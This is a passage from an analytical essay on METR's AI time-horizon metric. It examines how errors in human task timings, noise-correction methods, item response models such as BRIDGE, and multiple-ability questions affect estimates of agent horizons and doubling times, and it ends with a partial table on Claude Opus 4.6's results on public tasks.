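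Kwa and colleagues also gave the issues to three AI agents. The agents did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue required short comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents failed it in all of about 30 runs. However, the agents struggled for different reasons than the contractors, who often didn't know the tools. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

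If the same ratios held for METR's whole suite, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of a maintainer's work. The real gap is probably smaller, because METR designs its tasks to require little knowledge of a particular project. But contractors spent over a quarter of their time on those tasks reminding themselves of things like how to set up port forwarding. METR acknowledges on its web page of estimates that the human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the context.

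Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these problems make the measure worthless. The 140 engineers who timed the HCAST tasks came mainly from the professional networks of METR employees. They did about four tasks each, so one person's habits can affect several human times. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin considers a reason to work slowly. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task could win the speed bonus.

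The objection about hourly pay is weaker than it looks, because a contractor who could start another task would earn the same hourly rate there, plus the chance of another bonus. Working slowly would earn a contractor more only when no other task was available, and Kwa and colleagues saw people give up early to move on. The objection about recruitment is stronger, because three or four people from one network can't show how long humans in general take.

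METR says that top engineers would be faster and that different conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but it considers consistency more important than the exact convention. Kwa and colleagues say their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, who would then take longer than the measured human times.

Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times because they treat those times as fixed. This is only partly right. METR's bootstrap resamples whole tasks, each with its recorded time. Random errors in those times scatter the results more around the curve, which widens the intervals. But the bootstrap can't detect an error that most tasks share, such as one caused by slow contractors, or remove the bias that random errors cause.

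### What random errors do to the curve

Random errors in the outcome of a regression tend to average out, but those in the predictor distort the fitted line. In a small example, equal numbers of tasks truly take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the agent has an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 1. Each task is equally likely to be recorded at half or twice its true length.

| Recorded length | True lengths | Agent's success rate |
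|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 89% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 and 4 hours | 78% |
| 4 hours | 2 and 8 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 4 and 16 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 16 hours | 33% |

A logistic curve fitted to the recorded lengths has a slope of about 0.65 instead of 1. Its 50% horizon is 10.8 hours instead of 8, and its 80% horizon is about 1.25 hours instead of 2.

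The 50% horizon rises because all the tasks with the longest recorded times, 16 and 32 hours, are actually shorter than recorded. A task can only be recorded at 32 hours if someone overestimated its length, and the agent does better on such tasks than their recorded length suggests. The 80% horizon falls because some tasks recorded as short are actually long, and the agent often fails them.

Errors in the human times would not change the 50% horizon of an agent with a four-hour horizon, in the middle of the range, because overestimates among the longest recorded times would balance underestimates among the shortest. They would reduce only its slope and 80% horizon. Alexander Barry found a similar pattern in METR's research note on its modelling assumptions, where errors in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 but lowered 80% horizons throughout.

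The amount of flattening depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of task lengths. As a rule of thumb taken from linear regression, the slope shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true log lengths and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the errors. In the example this is two thirds, close to the 0.65 of the actual fit. METR's tasks range from a second to 30 hours, so $\tau^2$ is large and the flattening should be mild for the suite as a whole.

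*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study based on workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, simulates this effect. The simulation starts from a slope of 1.08 and adds random errors to the task lengths of 60,845 AI results. The slope falls to 0.27, the value found in the study, only when the median error reaches a factor of 5.5. The study concludes that such an error is implausibly large and that errors in task length are therefore unlikely to explain its shallow slope.

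### How large the errors are

In METR's research note, Barry also estimated the size of these errors. He assumed that each person's time equals the true length of the task multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for every task. He estimated that spread from tasks with several successful attempts. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6.

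Barry compared expert estimates made beforehand with successful attempts at the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4, so an estimate is less accurate than one timed attempt. His figures imply a median error of a factor of about 1.7 for an attempt and 2 for an estimate, much smaller than the typical error in the simulation above.

The comparison includes only tasks that someone completed under timed conditions. Most of the longest tasks have no timed completion, and experts may be worse at estimating how long those take.

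### Adding noise in order to remove it

Nobody can refit the curve with the true lengths, because nobody knows them. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", gets around this by making the data worse. If doubling the noise raises the horizon, removing the noise should lower it. Barry's procedure for each agent was as follows:

1. Choose an amount of extra noise, $\lambda$, where $\lambda=1$ adds as much as the data already contain.
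2. Multiply each human time by a random factor. The logarithm of this factor has variance $0.78^2\lambda/n$ for a task with $n$ successful attempts and $1.05^2\lambda$ for an expert estimate. SWAA tasks keep their times, because METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
3. Refit the success curve and note the horizon. Repeat with 200 noisy datasets for each value of $\lambda$.
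4. Fit the curve $h(\lambda)=h(0)\,e^{b\lambda}$ to the results, where $h(0)$ is the published horizon and $b$ measures how fast the horizon grows with noise.
5. Set $\lambda=-1$, which stands for data without any noise. The corrected horizon is $h(0)\,e^{-b}$.

For Opus 4.6, this lowers the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies a $b$ of about 0.45. At $\lambda=1$, the fitted 50% horizon would be nearly 19 hours. With about as much added noise as the data already contain, 95% of individual simulations gave results between no change and a 150% increase. So Barry can't rule out any correction from zero to a 60% reduction, which would leave a horizon anywhere from under five hours to 12 hours.

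He applied the same correction to other success curves:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, ceiling of 0.995 | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |

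The 50% horizons differ by more than three and a half hours before the correction and by about one hour after it. This suggests that much of the disagreement between the curves comes from noise in the long tasks. The shared slope changes least, probably because it is also estimated from agents whose horizons lie well within the suite's range of task lengths.

The four corrections agree on seven or eight hours, but this doesn't make the estimate precise, because they all use the same noise model and the same type of extrapolation. Step 4 uses an exponential curve, but a straight line through the same values (12 hours without added noise and 19 hours at $\lambda=1$) would reach about five hours at $\lambda=-1$. No data exist at negative noise levels to show which is better.

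SIMEX can also correct for a bias that isn't there. Barry's noise model assumes that recorded times scatter around the true length, but Zhao points out that true lengths can instead scatter around the recorded time. This happens, for example, if an expert writes down eight hours for every task that looks like a day's work, and the true lengths scatter evenly around eight hours on a log scale. With this kind of error, called Berkson error, long recorded times aren't systematic overestimates. This error would still shrink the slope in METR's fit, but the 50% horizon wouldn't change.

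Adding noise to such data would still raise a strong agent's horizon, and SIMEX would wrongly extrapolate to a value below the truth. Zhao shows this kind of over-correction for a different statistic, based on repeated runs. Over-correction could also affect Opus 4.6, because most of the longest tasks have expert estimates. The 36% correction may therefore be too large, even if Barry measured the size of the errors correctly.

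### Capping tasks at eight hours

In his other check, which requires no model of the noise, Barry set every human time above eight hours to exactly eight hours and refitted the curves. He believes several tasks really take at least that long, so eight hours is a cautious maximum. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by 10 to 15%, while the horizons of older agents and the 80% horizons changed less.

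Lowering the longest times is bound to lower the horizons somewhat, so the size of the change matters more than its direction. Some 50% horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap, so the fitted curves still predicted more than 50% success on the longest tasks. In its note, METR takes this as a sign that gross overestimates of a few long tasks aren't causing the long horizons.

The check is reasonable but covers only part of the problem. A task that truly takes two hours but was recorded at six is still recorded at six. Once no task is longer than eight hours, a horizon of ten or eleven hours is an extrapolation beyond all the data.

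### When errors change the growth rate

METR's best-known result is how fast horizons double. To see how errors affect it, suppose that recorded and true lengths are related by

$$\log t_{\text{recorded}} = a + b\,\log t_{\text{true}}$$

Errors in the human times change every horizon in the same way, because horizons are measured in recorded time. If $b=1$, all human times are wrong by the same factor $e^a$, so the trend moves up or down but its doubling time stays the same. If $b$ is greater than 1, the recorded times are more inflated for long tasks than for short ones, and horizons seem to double faster than they do.

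Kwa and colleagues show with an example that forecasts depend much less on the level of the time horizon than on its doubling time. If OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and the horizon doubles every 218 days, an agent with a horizon of one working month would arrive 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon delays that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Random errors in the human times also matter little, since the forecast date hardly changed when Kwa and colleagues multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread.

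METR argues in its January note that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the shortest times were right and the error grew steadily to a factor of two for the longest, correcting it would remove one of the 13 doublings and lengthen a doubling time of seven months to about seven and a half.

The same error matters far more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling every 3.3 months. If the tasks listed at 12 hours really take six, and the one-hour times are right, it doubled every 4.6 months. The January note credits this concern to Tom Cunningham of METR, who pointed out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because so few of the longer tasks had been timed.

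An error of this type did change the growth rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try six of the tasks. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, eight times the value that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to that category. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours, close to the assigned value of two.

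The short tasks' times were therefore far too low, which lowered the horizons of weak agents most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 agents on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but the error would shorten the doubling time and could explain much of the gap.

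Witkin expects a bias in the opposite direction. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but they couldn't save much time on the very short ones. METR's long horizons would then be overestimates, and the true growth would be slower than its charts show.

The few available timings don't support this. On METR's own code issues, the contractors were 14 to 18 times slower than the maintainers on the five-minute issues and less than six times slower on the 20-minute one, which they didn't fully solve. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the annotators' estimates and the contractors' times also disappeared on longer tasks. The time contractors spend reading instructions has a similar effect, because it can make up three quarters of a ten-minute task but hardly matters in an eight-hour one. These patterns would make growth look slower than it is. But none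 of these contractor timings is longer than three hours, while the recent acceleration depends on much longer tasks, and METR has no usable timings for most of those.

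## Learning difficulty from the agents

METR's fit takes a task's difficulty from its recorded human time, so a badly timed task distorts the success curve of every agent that tries it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each task's difficulty from the results of the AI systems that tried it, and uses human times only afterwards, to convert the difficulty scale into minutes. It can then also predict human times for tasks that nobody has timed.

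### From results to minutes

The method has four steps:

1. Put all results in one table, with a row for each task, a column for each AI system, and a pass or fail in each cell. METR's repeated runs count as a pass if at least half of them succeeded. In the table that Liu and colleagues used, 51% of the cells are filled.
2. Fit a two-parameter model, $p_{ij}=\sigma(\beta_i(\theta_j-b_i))$, to the whole table. This gives every task a difficulty $b_i$ and a slope $\beta_i$, and every AI system an ability $\theta_j$.
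3. Draw a straight line through METR's tasks, $\log t_i = c + d\,b_i$, where $t_i$ is the human time.
4. Read minutes off the line. For an untimed task, insert its difficulty. For an AI system's 50% horizon, insert its ability, because the system has an even chance where difficulty equals ability.

The line has an $R^2$ of 0.81, so difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Part of the good fit may come from the contrast between the very easy SWAA tasks and all the others, as it did for average success rates in METR's data. Liu and colleagues also argue for a straight line on the grounds that AI capability grows exponentially. The fit is a better argument, because the pace of progress doesn't show how difficulty relates to human time within a fixed set of tasks.

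They combined METR's 2025 suite with four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Human times | AI systems shared with METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 suite | 170 software tasks | At least half of the runs succeed | Used to draw the line | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software bug reports | The software's tests pass | Four broad categories | 6 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contest problems | Exact answer | Time of the first solution in the contest | 1 |
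| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | An AI judge gives at least 4 out of 5 | None used | 0 |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine learning competitions | Three separate criteria | None used | 0 |

The item response model can put two benchmarks on the same scale only through AI systems they share. If a system solves half the tasks in one benchmark and a tenth of those in another, the model rates the second benchmark's tasks as harder. Only six systems link SWE-bench Verified directly to METR's tasks. GDPval and MLE-bench have no direct link to METR's tasks and are connected through systems that were also tested on SWE-bench Verified or Cybench.

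A weak link between two benchmarks can shift all the predicted times on one of them. Developers on the SWE-bench leaderboard may have tuned their software to that benchmark. If this makes the six systems perform one unit of ability better there than on METR's tasks, every predicted SWE-bench time is too short by a factor of 2.26.

### Checking the predicted times

On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues checked whether the predicted time fell into the category that human annotators had chosen:

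| Annotated human time | Tasks | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |
| All | 500 | 42% |

BRIDGE did better than the alternatives it was compared with. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which estimated times from the task descriptions, got 7% right. However, predicting "15 minutes to 1 hour" for every task would have been right 52% of the time. Unlike a constant guess, BRIDGE does order the tasks to some extent. Its weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.23.

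Many predictions for tasks in the largest category must also be too short, since most SWE-bench predictions lie around 4 to 15 minutes. This is unexpected because BRIDGE's time estimates are based mainly on how long METR's contractors took. METR gave contractors four tasks that were annotated at under 15 minutes, and three took them longer than that, so correct predictions should tend to exceed the annotators' times.

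The results on Cybench look much better, with 12 of 13 predictions within a factor of two of the recorded time. Gemini 3 Pro's predictions were that close for five tasks and GPT-5.2's for one. A simpler method that used each task's average success rate was that close for two and underestimated how long the tasks take. Most of the systems that tried Cybench were strong, so a high success rate there doesn't mean that a task is easy. A joint model can account for this because it also estimates the systems' abilities.

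Thirteen tasks is a small sample, though, and Liu and colleagues included only tasks that at least one system had solved. The recorded times are also for the first solution in a contest, whereas METR averages its contractors' times. If contractors are slower than the fastest contestants, accurate predictions on METR's time scale should be longer than the recorded times.

The other predictions can't be checked against human times. For MLE-bench, Liu and colleagues treated a valid submission, an above-median score and a medal as three tasks. The model's difficulty estimates were highest for medals, mostly 4 to 64 hours of human work. That ordering is reassuring but expected, because a medal requires a valid submission and normally an above-median score. Many GDPval tasks were estimated at 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to reflect their real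 work. The AI judge had no expert solutions for comparison, and a lenient judge would make the tasks look easy.

### A doubling about every six months

To measure the trend, Liu and colleagues took the strongest AI system from each two-month period since 2022 and converted its ability to minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours by the end of 2025. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and Liu and colleagues call the agreement independent validation.

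It is only partly independent. All of the minutes ultimately come from METR's human times, and the abilities of the earliest systems, such as GPT-3.5, are estimated only from METR's own results. The later part of the trend provides new evidence, because the ability estimates for every system released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet come entirely from other benchmarks.

The horizon lengths in BRIDGE agree less well with METR's. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest ability in BRIDGE, with a horizon of about two hours. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, an earlier system, at 138 minutes on its 2025 suite and 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1.

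The direction of BRIDGE's regression may explain part of the gap. BRIDGE regresses log human time on difficulty, which estimates how long a task of a given difficulty takes on average. This is appropriate for predicting how long an untimed task would take. A time horizon depends on how difficult tasks of a given length are, so the regression should predict difficulty from log human time, as Nguyen and Fithian describe in their general outline of the procedure.

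The two regressions give different conversions because the points scatter around the line. Regressing difficulty on log time and then inverting the result gives a steeper conversion:

$$d_{\text{inverted}} = \frac{d}{R^2} = \frac{d}{0.81}$$

Each unit of difficulty would then correspond to 2.74 times as much human time instead of 2.26, and the doubling time would fall from six months to just under five. If METR's average task takes four minutes, a two-hour horizon would become almost four and a half hours.

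If all of the scatter came from errors in the human times, BRIDGE's direction of regression would be better, because errors in a regression's outcome variable tend to average out. But some of the scatter surely reflects real differences between tasks of the same length, so the right answer probably lies between the results of the two directions.

Estimating difficulty first doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Nguyen and Fithian tried it on METR's data, using a one-parameter model for the difficulties and a spline to relate them to human time. The result was nearly as good as their Models 1 and 2.

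BRIDGE's 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon, while METR's fits usually give a smaller fraction. BRIDGE orders tasks by predicted time, so an unusually hard one-hour task counts as a longer task. This removes the variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length, which METR's 80% horizons include. BRIDGE's figure is therefore closer to the horizon for a typical task than for a randomly chosen one.

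### Scales without a natural zero or unit

Until the third step, BRIDGE's ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as in any ordinary item response analysis. The analyst has to set both by convention, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method models average scores on whole benchmarks and fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer science benchmark, sets Kimi K2.7 to 0 and makes one unit of log-odds equal to ten points.

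None of these scales has a human unit. Ho and colleagues concede that a capability of 2.6 isn't informative by itself. They offer a conversion based on METR's horizons, in minutes:

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

Here $C$ is the capability score, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to a horizon of about three hours. The scores predict log horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.85. This conversion uses the horizons of AI systems, whereas BRIDGE uses human completion times for individual tasks.

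### Scores that depend on other agents

In a joint fit, unlike in METR's, a new agent changes the estimated difficulties and slopes of the tasks, which can change every other agent's ability. Apart from the influence of the priors, the ability of agent $j$ satisfies

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,(y_{ij}-p_{ij})=0$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each pass counts in proportion to the task's slope. In BRIDGE, METR's tasks have an average slope of 3.92 and GDPval's 1.10, so a pass on a typical METR task counts as much as three or four on GDPval. If new agents change these slopes, two older agents can swap places even though nobody has run either of them again.

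The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch ranks Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the rankings differ because the benchmarks do. In their data, Gemini 3 Pro has results on four benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's systems tend to do better on that benchmark than their overall capability predicts. BRIDGE's ranking, and its two-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, may therefore reflect a strength in fixing bugs.

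Task slopes are hard to estimate because there are many tasks and few AI systems. The slopes do seem to differ, since *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) rejects equal slopes on all eight of the safety benchmarks it examines and finds that they vary about tenfold within each one. But when the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one fit were estimated again in a second fit, they kept only 28% of their slope on one benchmark and 38% on another, because much of their apparent steepness was luck. With priors that pull extreme slopes towards typical values, they kept 68% and 76%.

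A larger sample helps only partly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares slopes estimated from two halves of a pool of 102 AI systems, also using priors. The rank correlation averages 0.61, which the paper calls strong, but two tasks can still easily change order between the halves. BRIDGE also uses priors, but it has results from only 14 AI systems for METR's tasks, which set its time scale.

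An unreliable slope can make the difficulty unreliable too. If the log-odds of success are $\beta_i\theta_j+a_i$, the difficulty is $b_i=-a_i/\beta_i$. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this ratio becomes unstable when the slope is close to zero. Suppose an agent of ability 0 succeeds at a task 27% of the time, so that $a_i=-1$. With a slope of 0.5, the task's difficulty is 2. Halving the slope to 0.25 raises the difficulty to 4 and makes BRIDGE's predicted human time five times longer, although the agent's success rate is the same.

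Difficulty is even harder to estimate for tasks that no system has solved, because the results set no upper limit on it and the estimate depends on the prior. This is why Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of Cybench. Many of METR's longest tasks probably have the same problem in their data, because the strongest of the 14 systems had a horizon of only about an hour.

### Abilities that match METR's horizons

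Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, which also estimates difficulties from agents' results, gives each agent an ability $\alpha_j$ as well as a time horizon. They rescaled the abilities with the formula

$$2^{\,u+v\alpha_j}\ \text{minutes}$$

and chose $u$ and $v$ to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost exact, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 on the log scale. Model 2's own time horizons were visibly further from METR's figures than its abilities were.

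METR's model and Model 2 can rank agents alike even if they assign tasks different difficulties, because both scores depend mainly on how many tasks an agent completes. In a fit with a shared slope, agents that attempted the same tasks rank in order of their weighted total of successes. METR's separate slopes and Model 2's extra terms complicate this only slightly.

The distances between agents also match, which the ranking alone doesn't explain. At the shared slope of about 0.84 implied by METR's figures, an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 20% as tasks become 27 times longer. That range is wider than the 15-fold stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat. An agent's total therefore depends on many tasks outside that stretch, where difficulty rises linearly with log human time.

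The bend matters much more when ability is converted to minutes. Ignoring the scatter in difficulty, and with $\beta$ as the shared slope, the two log horizons are

$$\log_2 h_j^{\text{linear}}=\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta}, \qquad \log_2 h_j^{\text{Model 2}}=f^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta}\right)$$

The curve $f$ maps log human time to difficulty. Its inverse depends on the shape of $f$ at one point, which may lie in the flat stretch.

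Suppose three agents have true horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, and difficulty again rises only a seventh as steeply between the first two as between the last two. A straight-line scale that is right about the weakest and strongest agents puts the middle one at about 5 minutes. That understates its horizon by a factor of almost six, but it is right as an ability score because the middle agent is barely better than the weakest one.

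METR's figures can therefore be sound measures of ability even where the minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting abilities directly when it is doubtful that the horizons are valid. They also point out that the match would have failed if $f$ had departed further from a straight line.

An $R^2$ of 0.996 also allows individual agents to deviate from the fit. If log horizons are spread evenly over 14 doublings, the typical deviation is a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%. That is negligible over several years of progress but large enough to change the order of two agents with similar horizons.

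Under this reinterpretation, METR's chart still shows steady growth, because a straight line on its log-time scale represents steady growth in ability. But the chart no longer supports a forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks, because that depends on how difficulty rises with human time beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

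## One ability or several

METR's fit gives each agent a single ability, and so do Nguyen and Fithian's models. Both therefore assume that tasks keep the same order of difficulty for every agent, whatever the tasks are about. If the slope is also shared, the gap in log-odds between two tasks must be the same for every agent.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of its runs on a debugging task and 50% of its runs on a cybersecurity task, a gap of 1.4 in log-odds. If agent B succeeds in 50% of its debugging runs, the shared-slope fit predicts that it succeeds in 20% of its cybersecurity runs. If B instead succeeds in 70% of its cybersecurity runs, it is worse than A at debugging and better at cybersecurity, and a single ability score per agent cannot produce both results.

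One ability per agent can be enough even when the order of difficulty doesn't follow human time. For example, a certain one-hour task may be harder than a certain two-hour task for every agent. Human time is then a poor measure of difficulty, which makes METR's curve fit badly. The curve also fits badly when one ability isn't enough, so the two problems are easy to confuse.

### Looking for a second ability

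A multidimensional item response model gives each agent several abilities. With two, the probability that agent $j$ succeeds at task $i$ is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(a_{i1}\theta_{j1}+a_{i2}\theta_{j2}+d_i)$$

Here $\theta_{j1}$ and $\theta_{j2}$ might be the agent's skills in programming and security, $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ are how much the task depends on each, and $d_i$ is how easy the task is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares models of this kind on HarmBench, a test of whether AI systems refuse harmful requests, by hiding a fifth of the responses and predicting them from the rest. A second ability is worth adding if it improves those predictions.

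An analyst can also fit a model with one ability and look at the correlations between tasks that remain after accounting for it. If the agents that do unexpectedly well on one cybersecurity task also do unexpectedly well on the others, those tasks have something in common that the single ability doesn't account for. Factor analysis starts from the original correlations and looks for a small number of factors that could produce them. A common way to decide how many factors to keep is parallel analysis, in which analysts repeat the calculation on random data and discard any factor no larger than chance would produce.

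A test for differential item functioning checks whether one group of agents, such as Anthropic's, does better on a particular task than agents of the same estimated ability from another group, such as OpenAI's. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) includes this test for families of AI systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A difference shows that the task favours one group but doesn't explain why.

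No one appears to have published any of these tests in 2025 or 2026, either for METR's task-level results or for comparable results from other agents. Nguyen and Fithian assume that one ability is enough. METR has little data for such a test. With 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, the two-ability model above has 736 numbers to estimate, compared with 52 in METR's fit.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a less demanding method, which estimates one ability per benchmark and then runs a factor analysis on those abilities. METR could similarly estimate separate horizons for software, machine learning and cybersecurity. However, the method assumes that each task draws on only one of these abilities, and breaking into a server usually takes some programming as well as cybersecurity skill.

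Factor analyses of average scores on whole benchmarks are more common, and recent ones find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), that factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 AI systems and ten benchmarks. The share is 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which deals with economic benchmarks, and 90% across 19 systems and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). By contrast, a 2023 analysis of 29 systems found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

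*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect a single ability: all of these systems first learn by predicting internet text. But companies then train them further on tasks of their own choosing, which could make their strengths diverge.

Progress over time also inflates the dominant factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated among AI systems released at the same time, but release date accounts for three quarters of the variation in each. Across all release dates, the two skills then correlate at 0.75. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own benchmark correlations, including those with METR's time horizons, because systems released years apart differ on almost any task.

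There are also signs of a smaller second factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this factor is only borderline significant and distinguishes systems that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and possibly mathematics. Ho and colleagues describe this profile as common among Anthropic's Claude systems. Nearly all of METR's tasks longer than a minute are agentic, so the second factor could lengthen a Claude system's horizon relative to its results elsewhere without worsening the fit of METR's curve.

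### Correlations between METR's agents

Kwa and colleagues compared the success rates of each pair of agents across METR's tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.73, so agents largely succeed and fail at the same tasks. A model with a single ability predicts this, but some agreement is inevitable in a suite that runs from one-second questions to 30-hour projects. If two agents complete all 66 SWAA tasks in the 2025 suite and each completes an unrelated half of the other 104, their results still have a correlation of 0.28.

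To remove the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues calculated an excess success rate for each agent and task:

$$\frac{S_{\text{observed}}-S_{\text{predicted}}}{S_{\text{predicted}}}$$

Each agent's predicted success rate comes from its fitted curve. The average correlation between agents' scores is 0.38, compared with 0.71 for their raw success rates in the same analysis. Dividing by the predicted rate makes surprising successes count much more than surprising failures. An agent that always completes a task with a predicted success rate of 5% scores 19 on it, while one that never completes a task with a predicted rate of 95% scores −1. A few hard tasks could therefore have a large effect on the average correlation.

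The remaining correlation shows that some tasks are easier or harder for most agents than their length suggests. A model with one ability could explain this if it estimated each task's difficulty. A sign of a second ability would be one group of agents doing unexpectedly well on the same tasks where other agents do unexpectedly badly. An average correlation can't reveal this pattern.

In Kwa and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini had similar success rates on HCAST (58% and 61%), but o4-mini did much better on RE-Bench (27%, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A single ability can't reproduce this kind of difference, but RE-Bench had only seven tasks, so the gap is equivalent to succeeding on fewer than two more tasks.

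### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled with "messier" tasks. They listed 16 properties that often make real work harder than benchmark tasks, such as an environment that changes on its own, mistakes that can't be undone and scoring rules that aren't fully stated. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks average 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

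On HCAST, each additional point of messiness lowers the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicts. This is slightly more than the effect of doubling the human time, which lowers average success by about 7 percentage points. The effect of messiness may be exaggerated, because Kwa and colleagues chose properties they expected to cause trouble for the agents of the time.

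The effect of messiness is strong evidence that human time leaves out part of a task's difficulty. It is much weaker evidence for a second ability, because messy tasks may just be harder for every agent. If they required a separate ability that was improving more slowly, the gap between messy and tidy tasks should widen over time. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a widening gap. On tasks of less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy group. No task had a messiness score above 8, so we can't tell from these data whether the same holds for work as messy as a research paper.

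A property of a task can also affect people and agents in opposite ways. One HCAST task asks for a fact from a report stored in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues made the file and folder names meaningless and removed the report's name from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question called the document the "AR report", but its name was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

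### Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

In METR's research note, Alexander Barry refitted the curves without the public tasks, which are one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks that remain in Time Horizon 1.1. For most agents, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10% in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is the largest known effect of a few similar tasks on a horizon.

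Claude Opus 4.5 had already completed 28 of the 34 public tasks in every run. The other six were:

| Public task | Suite | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a small GPT-2 network into a chatbot | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best trade-off between network size and training steps | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
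| Repair a network with scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
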